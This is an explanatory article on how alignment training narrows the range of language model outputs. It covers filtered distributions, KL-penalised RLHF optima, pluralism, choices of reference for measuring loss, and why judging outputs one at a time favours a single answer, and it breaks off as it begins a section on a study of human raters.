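# Measuring whether alignment preserves the range of acceptable language model outputs

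## Language model outputs as distributions, and how alignment training changes them

Alignment training turns a language model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. It is meant to remove bad outputs, but it can also remove good ones, such as an uncommon opinion, an odd prose style or a valid solution that few people would think of. This loss is hard to see in any single answer, because every answer that remains may be acceptable. Researchers have therefore started to compare whole collections of outputs, often with measures first developed for image generators.

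### A response is one draw from a distribution

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$:

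$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} \pi(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})$$

where $y_{<l}$ stands for the tokens before position $l$. The output distribution is the full set of these probabilities, one for each possible response to the prompt. Nobody can write it out. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{100}$ possible responses of just twenty tokens, so in practice researchers learn about the distribution by sampling from it many times.

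Ordinary users see one output and rarely ask for a second. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirteen researchers who work with language models and found that they distrusted single outputs. One complained that "a single output from model A could have also come from model B". Another, before she could query the model with a program, had recruited her husband and a graduate student to type prompts into ChatGPT hundreds of times. Reif and colleagues also sampled many short biographies of a made-up historical figure and found that most of the characters were named Elara, a pattern that no single biography would reveal.

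The user or developer can adjust how adventurous the draws are with a setting called temperature. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, give the standard formula. At temperature $t$, the software raises each token's probability to the power $1/t$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$\pi_t(v) = \frac{\pi(v)^{1/t}}{\sum_u \pi(u)^{1/t}}$$

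Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At a temperature of $t=1$, these probabilities stay the same. At $t=0.5$ they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and as $t$ approaches 0, the first token's probability approaches 100%. At $t=2$ they become about 47%, 33% and 19%, and at very high temperatures they become nearly equal.

Raising the temperature can make a model less repetitive, but it makes unacceptable tokens more likely along with neglected good ones. This happens because the model gives every token some probability, even where grammar or sense rules out nearly the whole vocabulary. The risk of choosing an unacceptable token accumulates over a long response. If 1% of the probability at each step lies on tokens that would spoil the text, a response of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of avoiding them all. If the higher temperature raises that 1% to 3%, the chance falls to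 about 5%. Verine and colleagues conclude that temperature can usefully widen the range of a model's outputs only if training has preserved that wider range.

### The stages of alignment training

Pretraining, the first stage, produces a base model by training it to give high probability to the next token of real text. This moves the model's output distribution towards that of the training text, including its variety and its low-quality material. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, updated through 2026) gives an example. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, an online gambling law and a note on the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through alignment training, names Bush, adds his dates in office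 and stops.

Supervised fine-tuning is usually the next step. Developers collect prompts with good responses, written by people or other models, and train the model to predict those responses. As *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it, the loss is still next-token prediction, but the model now imitates the example responses. If those responses resemble each other, the output distribution will shift towards what they have in common.

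Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons instead of examples to copy. For each prompt, the developers have two responses, one of which a judge preferred. The most common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other (*WildTrace*, 2026). Because DPO learns from the difference between the two, the preferred response need not be excellent. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family of that name, describes a case where further imitation of another model's reasoning made the Olmo model worse, but the same material became useful again once the developers paired each response with a poorer one.

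Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the same sort of comparisons but trains a second model on them, the reward model, which learns to give any response a score. The language model then generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a language model can drift far from sensible text in pursuit of a high score. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

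$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the score, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another.

This objective has an exact solution that helps explain why a distribution narrows. The best distribution multiplies the starting probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the response's score, and rescales. If two responses start out equally probable and score 1.0 and 0.8, the first ends up about 7 times as probable as the second with $\beta = 0.1$, and about 22,000 times as probable with $\beta = 0.02$. Two responses with identical scores keep their original ratio whatever $\beta$ is, but exact ties are rare because a reward model produces scores with many decimal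 places. Reward models also have biases, and Lambert mentions one toward long answers. So a difference in score that no human reader would care about can become a very large difference in how often the language model gives each answer.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a fixed rule, such as a program that checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether a piece of code passes its tests. Exact ties are common because every correct solution can earn the same reward. But some developers drop the penalty at this stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) note in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 has none. Without the penalty, a model that solves a problem in ten ways and a model that always solves it the same way score equally well.

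Alignment training uses much more data than it once did. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern for RLHF in 2022, used roughly 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues report about 2.3 million examples, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 prompts for the reasoning version of Olmo 3. Training recipes also differ more than they used to. By 2026 several developers had begun to train separate specialist models, nine of them for Kimi K3, and then train one final model to reproduce all their skills. "Alignment training" therefore covers a family of procedures, and different models may lose variety for different reasons.

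### One hundred shades of blue

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a simple experiment in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, answers the prompt "Name a shade of blue" 100 times. The experiment compares the sets of answers from three setups: the model as released, the model prompted to generate a random string first and use it as a source of variety, and the model after further training with the paper's own method, mode-conditioned diversity alignment (MoDA).

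MoDA is a form of reinforcement learning. The same model receives six copies of the prompt, each starting with a different short label ("You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on). Each response earns a reward for quality and another for being unlike the other five. Because a model can easily be different by being irrelevant, a response earns the second reward only if its quality score reaches a threshold. MoDA sets this threshold separately for each prompt, using the scores of five responses by the original model.

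The 100 answers from the MoDA model contained 40 distinct shades. That was 122% more than the released model produced (which works out to 18 shades) and 150% more than the random-string technique produced (16 shades).

"Navy", or whatever shade the released model kept returning to, is a correct answer every time, and a person who wants one shade of blue loses nothing. Any loss falls on people who need more than one answer, or on everyone taken together. A designer who asks again for a fresh idea gets the old one. Five of the thirteen researchers whom Reif and colleagues interviewed were using models to generate data by repeatedly calling the same open-ended prompt, and uniform output was a serious problem for them. When a great many people put similar questions to the same model, repetition that is harmless in one conversation could make the wider culture more uniform. *Forty Shades of Blue*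 gives the example of Albert Einstein's birthday, for which only one answer is right and a model should always give it.

The gap between 18 and 40 shows that the released Qwen3-8B could be made to produce more shades than it ordinarily did. It does not show that alignment training removed 22 shades, because the released model had already had that training and the experiment did not include its base model. The missing shades may still have been in the released model's distribution. A shade with a probability of 1% has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 draws, but a shade with a probability of 0.1% has only about a 10% chance. MoDA brought in no outside data on colours, so most of the extra shades were probably in the released model all along, at probabilities too low to show up in 100 samples. Whether a shade is rare or absent hardly matters to a user, but it matters a lot to anyone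 measuring what training removed, and a small sample often can't show which it is.

### Telling whether two texts are alike

Shades of blue are easy to count because two answers either name the same colour or they don't. Most text is harder to compare. One interviewed researcher had asked for stories about a boy and his pet and got a range of plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and she wondered whether the stories were similar. Comparing thousands of responses by computer requires a workable way to judge similarity.

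The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. Sentence Transformers' *Quickstart*, the introductory guide to a widely used software library, describes it as a vector of fixed size, so short and long sentences get lists of the same length. Developers train embedding models to give similar lists to texts with related meanings. An example from Sentence Transformers uses a small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns each text into 384 numbers, to compare "The weather is lovely today", "It's so sunny outside!" and "He drove to the stadium". The similarities are as follows, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

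| | Lovely weather | Sunny | Stadium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovely weather | 1.000 | 0.666 | 0.105 |
| Sunny | 0.666 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| Stadium | 0.105 | 0.141 | 1.000 |

The two remarks about the weather share almost no words, but their embeddings are close together. Each is the other's nearest neighbour, meaning the item in the set with the most similar embedding. The stadium sentence's nearest neighbour is the sunny one, but their similarity is only 0.141, so the two have little to do with each other. Some item is always nearest, so a useful measure has to consider how close the neighbour is as well as which text it is.

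MoDA's reward for difference does this with the same embedding model. It takes the similarity between a response and its nearest neighbour among the other five, subtracts it from 1 and halves the result. If the three sentences above were responses to one prompt, the weather remarks would each score 0.17 and the stadium sentence 0.43. Near-duplicates score close to 0, however many unusual responses the group contains. Precision and recall for text usually use nearest neighbours too, but the neighbours come from two collections, the model's outputs and a set of reference texts.

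### What did the model lose?

The distance between two texts' embeddings doesn't measure the quality of either text, as some of the other samples in *Forty Shades of Blue* show. When asked six times to name a cocktail made with rum, the released Qwen3-8B suggested a Piña Colada three times and a Margarita three times. Half of this narrow set of answers was wrong, because a Margarita is made with tequila. Varied outputs can also be wrong. When the MoDA model was asked for a random reply to the chess opening 1. b3, one of its six roles proposed 2. d4, which is a move for White when it is Black's turn.

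Whether a narrower output distribution is good or bad depends on which outputs were lost. The base Llama model's ramble about gambling laws and the calendar added variety, but users are better off without it. Karouzos and colleagues similarly distinguish the removal of incorrect outputs from a narrowing among the correct ones. If alignment training removed only unacceptable responses, it would leave the filtered distribution, which is the base model's distribution without those responses and with the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Real training may leave some unacceptable responses or also remove many acceptable ones, and a count of distinct answers cannot show whether the model lost bad outputs, good ones, or both.

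## Which outputs an aligned model should keep

To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to decide which responses are acceptable and how often each should appear. Frequency is easy to overlook, but a model can give only acceptable answers and still almost never give most of them. Whether that counts as a loss depends on the distribution used for comparison.

### The filtered distribution

Let $r(x,y)$ be 1 if response $y$ is an acceptable answer to prompt $x$, and 0 if it is not. The simplest definition of the range of acceptable outputs is the set of all responses with $r=1$. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that fine-tuning never pushes a probability to exactly zero, so the fine-tuned model can still produce anything the base model could. However, training can make some answers extremely rare. To detect that loss, the definition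 must include the relative probabilities of the acceptable responses as well as the set itself.

The filtered distribution takes its proportions from the base model:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

$Z$ is the share of the base model's responses that pass the filter. Dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to one.

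Suppose a base model answers a prompt with A 50% of the time, B 20%, C 8%, D 2%, and something unacceptable the other 20%. Then $Z$ is 0.8. The table compares the filtered distribution with a collapsed model that gives only two answers.

| Answer | Base model | Filtered distribution | Collapsed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 62.5% | 95% |
| B | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| C | 8% | 10% | 0% |
| D | 2% | 2.5% | 0% |
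| Unacceptable | 20% | 0% | 0% |

A judge could read answers from the filtered distribution or the collapsed model all day without finding a bad one. But filtering leaves A 2.5 times as common as B, as it was in the base model, while in the collapsed model A is 19 times as common as B, and C and D have gone. (A real model would keep them at some tiny probability. Zero makes the arithmetic easier.)

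Kim and colleagues see the preserved ratios as the main benefit, because they hold part of the model's knowledge. They give the example of two sentences, one saying that potatoes were first cultivated in South America and the other saying Africa. If the base model gives the first sentence 100 times the probability of the second, and both pass the filter, the ratio is still 100 to 1 afterwards.

### Why no acceptable distribution is closer to the base model

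Plenty of distributions never give an unacceptable output. A model that repeats one acceptable sentence forever would qualify, as Kim and colleagues note. The filtered distribution is the one that changes the base model least, if Kullback–Leibler divergence is the measure of change. For a candidate distribution $q$, that divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

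The proof is short. Take any $q$ that gives only acceptable responses. For each of those responses the base probability equals $Z$ times the filtered probability, so $Z\,p$ can replace $\pi_{\text{base}}$ in the sum:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) - \log Z$$

The term $-\log Z$ is the same for every candidate. The other term cannot be negative, and it is zero only when $q$ and $p$ are identical. So the filtered distribution alone has the smallest divergence.

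In the example, removing the bad 20% requires a divergence from the base model of at least $-\log 0.8$, or about 0.22 with natural logarithms. The collapsed model's divergence is 0.54. The extra 0.32 is its divergence from the filtered distribution, so more than half of its departure from the base model does not come from removing bad outputs.

The divergence is calculated from the candidate to the base model. In the other direction, it would be infinite for every candidate that rules out an output the base model can produce, so it could not be used to choose among them.

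Anyone with a working filter can sample from the filtered distribution by drawing responses from the base model until one passes. On average, this takes 1.25 draws in the example, and 10,000 if only one response in 10,000 is acceptable. Building a model that generates the same distribution token by token is harder. Suppose the filter forbids the word "malaria". Filtering whole responses makes openings about mosquitoes and rising risks less common, because they often lead to that word. A ban that acts only when the word is about to appear leaves those openings as common as before and makes the response continue with a different word. Kim and colleagues prove, on the standard assumption that P does not equal NP, that for some filters no efficient token-by-token model can match the filtered distribution exactly. The filtered distribution can still serve as a standard of comparison.

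### What reinforcement learning aims at

The optimum of the RLHF objective with its KL penalty is the starting distribution with each probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves that this optimum is unique using little more than the fact that KL divergence is never negative, and notes that control theorists reached the same form in the 2000s. If the reward is 1 for acceptable responses and 0 for the rest, every acceptable response's probability is multiplied by the same number, $e^{1/\beta}$, before rescaling, so the proportions among A, B, C and D don't change. The unacceptable share falls from 20% to 8.4% at $\beta = 1$, to 3.3% at $\beta = 0.5$ and to about 0.001% at $\beta = 0.1$. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, prove that the optimum approaches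 the filtered distribution as $\beta$ approaches zero.

In theory, then, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward and a small penalty should remove the bad answers and keep all the good ones. But with a small penalty, the filtered distribution scores only slightly higher on the objective than the collapsed model. The scores are 0.978 and 0.946 at $\beta = 0.1$, and 0.9998 and 0.9995 at $\beta = 0.001$. With no penalty, they tie. Kruszewski and colleagues accordingly defend the filtered distribution as a target and attribute the loss of variety to how training approaches it. Standard training minimises the divergence from the model to the target, which stays finite when the model omits answers (0.32 for the collapsed model). The divergence from the target to the collapsed model would be infinite, because that model never produces C or D. Kruszewski and colleagues train theorem-proving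 models with measures between these two divergences.

Graded rewards cause a different problem. Suppose A gets a reward of 1.0, B, C and D each get 0.8, and unacceptable answers get 0. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal model produces A 92.5% of the time, B 5%, C 2% and D 0.5%. This is nearly the collapsed model, and it results from slightly lower rewards for three acceptable answers, not from a failure of training.

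The choice of starting point also matters, because the penalty's reference model has often already been through supervised fine-tuning. Kruszewski and colleagues, for example, used a theorem prover that had already been fine-tuned this way as their "base". A model could match a filtered version of that starting point perfectly and still lack answers that were lost in the earlier fine-tuning.

### Equal weight, human writing and public opinion

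*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) challenges the target itself, because under common settings, including equal rewards and a weak penalty, the optimum concentrates its probability on few answers. For example, if a base model gives one correct solution 99% of the time and three others 1% of the time between them, the filtered distribution preserves that imbalance. The paper instead proposes aiming for uniform coverage of all high-reward answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a similar target, in which each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so equally good outcomes are equally likely.

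Equal weight is appealing where validity is all that matters. An unusual proof, for example, is as valid as a familiar one. Equal weight is also related to the filtered distribution. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, point out that if the base distribution is uniform, the closest distribution to it that satisfies the constraints is the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. With a pass-or-fail filter, that distribution gives equal weight to everything that passes.

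But equal weight requires someone to decide what counts as one answer. If "navy" and "navy blue" count as two shades, that colour gets twice the weight. If every acceptable string of words counts separately, long responses get most of the weight because there are many more of them. Equal weight also magnifies the filter's mistakes. If a false statement with a probability of 0.1% passes the filter, it stays near 0.1% in the filtered distribution, but equal weight makes it as common as the best answer. If both potato sentences passed, each would get 50%.

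Human writing is a more natural standard for essays or stories. Human responses to a prompt don't depend on any model, and they can include answers that the base model would never give. They need a filter too, because people also write things that an assistant should not. In practice, few prompts have hundreds of human responses to compare against. For many open-ended questions, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, doubt that any data on the frequency of human responses exists.

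Where such data exists, as in opinion surveys, a model could aim to match the proportion of people who hold each opinion or preference. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue for this target in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They imagine a restaurant chain that asks a model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The chain's decision may depend on whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, but a model that always names the majority's choice doesn't show the proportions.

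Xiao and colleagues' main claim is that ordinary RLHF fails to match the proportions of people who prefer each response, even with a perfect reward model. Suppose 51% of people prefer one response and 49% another. Under the standard model of preferences, the two rewards differ by only 0.04. Without a KL penalty, the language model that maximises reward gives the majority's choice every time. The penalty helps only by pulling the language model towards its starting proportions, which need not resemble anyone's preferences. If it starts at 80% for the majority's choice and 20% for the other, the optimum gives the majority's choice 81% of the time when the weight on the penalty, $\beta$, is 1, 86% when it is 0.1 and 99.5% when it is 0.01. Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards spread, which makes the optimum 51% and 49%. In practice they had to confine the method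 to responses that resemble natural language.

The choice between these references can greatly change a measurement. Suppose people answer the earlier prompt with A 40% of the time, B 20%, C 20%, D 10% and E 10%, where E is an acceptable answer that the base model never gives. The table shows how much of each reference a model can still produce, which is the idea behind recall.

| Reference | Collapsed model | Filtered base model |
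|---|---|---|
| Filtered distribution | 87.5% | 100% |
| People's answers | 60% | 90% |
| Equal weight on A to E | 40% | 80% |

The same collapsed model has lost an eighth, two fifths or three fifths of the acceptable range, depending on the reference chosen. A diversity score uses no reference, but someone still has to decide how much diversity the prompt calls for. In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) note that a narrow distribution is entirely appropriate when the people it should represent agree.

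### Three kinds of pluralism

All the references so far describe what a model does over many samples. On contested questions, a model could instead put all the reasonable views in one response. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three aims that people often conflate as pluralism.

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas that the public regards as acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer *correct* if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer *reasonable* if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions, for example for safety. The window for a prompt is the set of all its reasonable answers, and a model is Overton-pluralistic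 if it presents all of them.

A model is steerably pluralistic if, when asked, it responds in a way that faithfully reflects any one of a set of attributes. The developers choose the set, which might include cultures, schools of thought or particular values.

Under distributional pluralism, the survey standard described above, a model is as likely to give each response as a chosen population is.

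Wu and Bodhwani use the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic response would cover the cases for broad expansion, for expansion with exemptions and for keeping current car access. A steerable model told to prioritize people with limited mobility would do so coherently. If 50%, 30% and 20% of residents held the three positions, a distributionally pluralistic model would give them in those proportions across many samples.

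A model can meet one of these aims without meeting another, which matters for measurement. A model that always gives the same balanced summary of three positions is fully Overton-pluralistic, but an evaluator who counted distinct responses would call it collapsed. In the A-to-D example, D is harder to get from the collapsed model, but the model might still be steerable if a user who asks for D's point of view gets a fair account of it.

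Each aim can fail in a different way. Presenting every view can create a false balance between strong and weak positions, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each one has. Steering a model toward a group's views can stereotype the group. Matching a population reproduces its harmful opinions as often as they occur, unless a filter removes them. It also requires choosing a population, and there is no obvious choice for a general assistant.

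A good match with a whole population can also be misleading. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size, where 80% of the first and 20% of the second favour some option. A model that swaps these two figures still matches the overall support of 50%, but its estimate for each group is wrong by 60 percentage points.

### Objections to the base model as a reference

The reasons for comparing an aligned model with its base model are largely practical. The base model can supply any number of responses to any prompt, and the comparison isolates what alignment training changed. Human responses would differ from the aligned model's for many reasons besides alignment.

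The proportions of the model's outputs, however, reflect its training text, and so, according to Sorensen and colleagues, the people who write on the internet. How often people write something is a poor guide to how many believe it, and a worse one to how good it is. Khalifa and colleagues found that a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women only 7.4% of the time. A filter that checks each biography separately can't correct this, because each biography of a man is acceptable on its own.

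Their remedy keeps the base model but adds a condition on the whole distribution, that half the biographies should be about women. The distribution closest to the base model's that meets this condition multiplies the probability of every biography of a woman by about 6.8 and that of every other biography by about 0.54, leaving the proportions within each group unchanged. The trained model reached about 36% instead of half. An aligned model therefore doesn't have to keep the base model's proportions, but someone has to notice which ones are objectionable and supply better ones, and nobody has done this for most prompts.

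A filter also cannot add outputs. If the base model gives an acceptable view a probability of one in a million, the filtered distribution in the example gives it 1.25 in a million. By this standard, an aligned model that never expresses the view has lost almost nothing, however many people hold it, and a model that learned the view during alignment training gets no credit. Comparison with the base model is therefore a suitable way to measure what training removed, but a poor way to decide what an assistant should be able to say.

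The third objection is that a base model has a different output distribution for every prompt, and small changes in the prompt can greatly alter its range. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this with metaphors. They asked three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B) to complete sentences such as "time is a" about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. They drew 100 completions for each topic with each of three prompts. The basic prompt introduced a metaphor about the topic. The second began with three well-known metaphors as examples. The third put "Sure! Happy to help." before the basic prompt to imitate an assistant.

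Llama compared time to many things with the basic prompt, including a rubber band and a worm, but 87% of its completions called time a river with the assistant's opening. Olmo 3 and Qwen3 most often called it a thief, in 85% and 76% of completions. The effect was weaker for other topics. Llama called doubt a shadow in 51% of completions, and its most common image for language, a bridge, appeared in only 21%. Still, the assistant's opening produced the most uniform answers across all three models, none of which had been through alignment training.

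The choice of examples also mattered. When the examples compared things to a rollercoaster, a drug and a storm, 99% of the metaphors for time were rivers or thieves. When they used a library, a garden and a kettle, only 29% were, and the rest included 26 different images.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that the convergence is latent in the base model and that alignment training reveals and amplifies it. Their fine-tuning experiments support this. They trained the Llama base model on 950 general instructions and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics, and it settled on favourite images for most of the topics. Adding one example with the favourite image raised its share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. One example with an implausible image, such as time as a sandwich, had almost no effect, and the model picked up the sandwich image only after five to seven copies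 of the example were added.

This is good evidence that narrowness can exist before alignment, though it covers only one task and five topics. Some of the variety under the basic prompt may be an artefact, because those completions often strayed from the expected format and the program that extracted the images handled them badly. Pretraining data may also contain assistant-like text, which Fortier and colleagues suggest is one reason Qwen3 converged so readily. Later training still made responses more similar in their measurements. Across 100 open-ended prompts, the average similarity between Tülu 3.1 8B's responses rose from 0.71 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.80 after preference optimisation, while Olmo 3 7B's rose only from 0.79 to 0.82.

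When a base model is the reference, the measured loss depends on how that model is prompted. An aligned model that nearly always says "river" has lost a great deal compared with Llama under the basic prompt, but almost nothing compared with Llama under the assistant's opening. The second comparison has the advantage of holding the situation fixed and changing only the training, but it also builds the narrowing into the reference. Users of the aligned model get the assistant by default, so they no longer see the worms and rubber bands, whether training destroyed those outputs or merely made the assistant's manner permanent. Measuring the base model under several prompts and reporting how much the result varies seems safer than picking one.

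The range of an aligned model's outputs also depends on the prompt. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) counts a model as biased on a prompt if at least 20 of 30 responses give the same answer where several would be valid. It calls the bias deep if the model usually still gives that answer when the prompt is reframed, and shallow otherwise. A shallow bias is a much smaller loss, because a user can get other answers by rewording the prompt.

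### Who decides what is acceptable

For a formal proof, a program can supply $r(x,y)$ without dispute. For most other text, $r(x,y)$ comes from a person, a committee's guidelines or a model trained on people's judgments, and people disagree. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 37% between trained annotators and 23% between annotators and researchers.

Suppose that, in the example, ten judges all accept A, B and C, but only six accept D. If a majority is enough, D stays in the filtered distribution at 2.5%. If the judges must be unanimous, D drops out, and the collapsed model's coverage of the reference rises from 87.5% to 90%, even though the model hasn't changed. A third option is to weight each answer by the share of judges who accept it, which is like picking a judge at random each time. D then gets about 1.5%. This gives minority judgments some influence, but it also occasionally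 lets through answers that nine in ten judges find intolerable.

When judges give scores instead of verdicts, Sorensen and colleagues suggest modelling each member of a chosen jury separately and combining the scores with an explicit formula, for instance

$$w_\alpha^{\,1-\alpha} = \frac{j_1^{\,1-\alpha} + \dots + j_n^{\,1-\alpha}}{n}$$

where $j_1$ to $j_n$ are the jurors' scores, $w_\alpha$ is the combined score and $\alpha$ sets the aversion to inequality. At $\alpha = 0$ the combined score is a plain average, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches the score of the least satisfied juror. Suppose three jurors give one response 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and give another 0.6 each. The average favours the divisive response, 0.63 to 0.60. The least-satisfied rule favours the other, 0.6 to 0.1. The formula doesn't say which value of $\alpha$ is right, or who should sit on the jury, and it assumes that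 one juror's 0.6 means the same as another's. It does put those choices where others can dispute them. Kruszewski and colleagues ask for similar openness about the target distribution itself.

A filter drawn from a narrow set of examples can do lasting damage. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulates repeated rounds of training on simple statistical distributions, with a verifier that selects each round's data according to its own limited reference. When the selected data replaced the old data each round, the smallest component of the mixture disappeared with samples of 100 and 300, and its weight fell almost to zero with samples of 500. Language models are far more complicated, but measuring them carries the same danger. If the filter wrongly rejects a minority's answers, the filtered distribution will not contain them, and a model that has stopped giving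 those answers will appear to have lost nothing.

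## What judging outputs one at a time can and cannot show

Most evaluations of language models rely on per-output judgments, in which a person or a program rates one response, or compares two, without considering what else the model would say. Alignment training also uses these judgments to determine which responses to reward, and they supply the filter $r(x,y)$ that defines the acceptable outputs. They are a good way to find bad responses, but they show much less about how many good responses a model can still give.

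### Ratings, preferences, reward models and judges

The most direct method is to ask people to rate responses, for example from 1 to 5. Because one person's 4 may be another's 3, developers often ask which of two responses is better instead. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns these preferences into scores. It assumes that each response has a reward $r$, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

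$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

A response that leads by 0.2 wins 55% of comparisons, and one that leads by 1 wins 73%.

Reward models learn to predict such scores, but they can also learn to reward superficial features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) examines biases involving length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text.

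A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge with suitable instructions. It may score each response separately, choose between two or rank a list. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) shows each pair to the judge in both orders and averages the results, because the order can affect the choice. Song (2026) describes this problem in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, along with judges' preferences for longer responses and for responses from their own model family. Human judgment is also an imperfect standard, because people often agree too little about complex reasoning and code, as Song notes.

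Ranking outputs still means judging each one separately, so if the best joke in a list appears twice, the two copies take the top two places.

### Why the average favours a single answer

Let $s(y)$ be the score of response $y$ and $q(y)$ the probability that a model gives it. The model's average score is

$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y)\, s(y)$$

This average score is linear in $q$. If a developer sends 30% of requests to one model and 70% to another, the average for all requests is 30% of the first model's average plus 70% of the second's, so a mixture can't score higher than the best model in it. Any model with varied outputs is equivalent to a mixture of models that each give one answer every time, so no model can score higher than one that always gives the top-scoring answer.

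Suppose the four acceptable answers from the earlier example score 9, 8.8, 8.5 and 8.

| Answer | Score | Filtered distribution | Collapsed model | Always A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 62.5% | 95% | 100% |
| B | 8.8 | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| C | 8.5 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| D | 8 | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average score** | | **8.875** | **8.99** | **9** |

The model with the fewest answers has the highest average. If the unacceptable answers score 2, the base model averages 7.5. Removing bad answers raises the average a lot, to 8.875, and then removing good ones raises it slightly, to 8.99. An evaluator who sees only the averages cannot tell which increase came from removing good answers.

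Pairwise comparisons can make the second improvement look much larger. Suppose a judge always chooses the higher-scoring answer and splits ties evenly. The collapsed model then wins 67% of its comparisons with the filtered distribution, and the model that always outputs A wins 69%. On a leaderboard this would be a clear lead, even though all three models produce only acceptable answers.

If A, B, C and D all scored 9, all three models would average 9. Collapse would no longer raise the average, but a model that gave only one of the answers would still score the same as a model that gave all four. More samples or a more accurate judge wouldn't help, because an answer's score doesn't depend on how often the model gives it. In the RLHF objective, only the KL penalty depends on the distribution as a whole.

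Some training algorithms sample several responses at once but do not reward variety among them. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common example. As Song explains, it compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. The group serves only as a baseline, so a response that scores above the average becomes more probable even if it duplicates others in the group.

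Sometimes a model is right to give the same answer every time. If a claim has an 80% chance of being true given the evidence, a model that always answers "probably" is more useful than one that answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time. Variety is useful for jokes, names or research ideas, but the average score gives developers no reason to preserve it.

All this holds even if the judge is perfect. If judges give unusual answers lower scores than they deserve, variety among equally good answers will also lower the average score.

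### Responses that divide human raters

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied how well automatic scores match human ones when several answers are reasonable. They took 50 open-ended prompts based on real conversations with chatbots and collected 25 human ratings for each of 15 responses per prompt, or 18,750 ratings. They also collected 25 human preferences for each of 10 pairs of responses per prompt, or 12,500 preferences. Six reward models and four language model judges then scored the same material.

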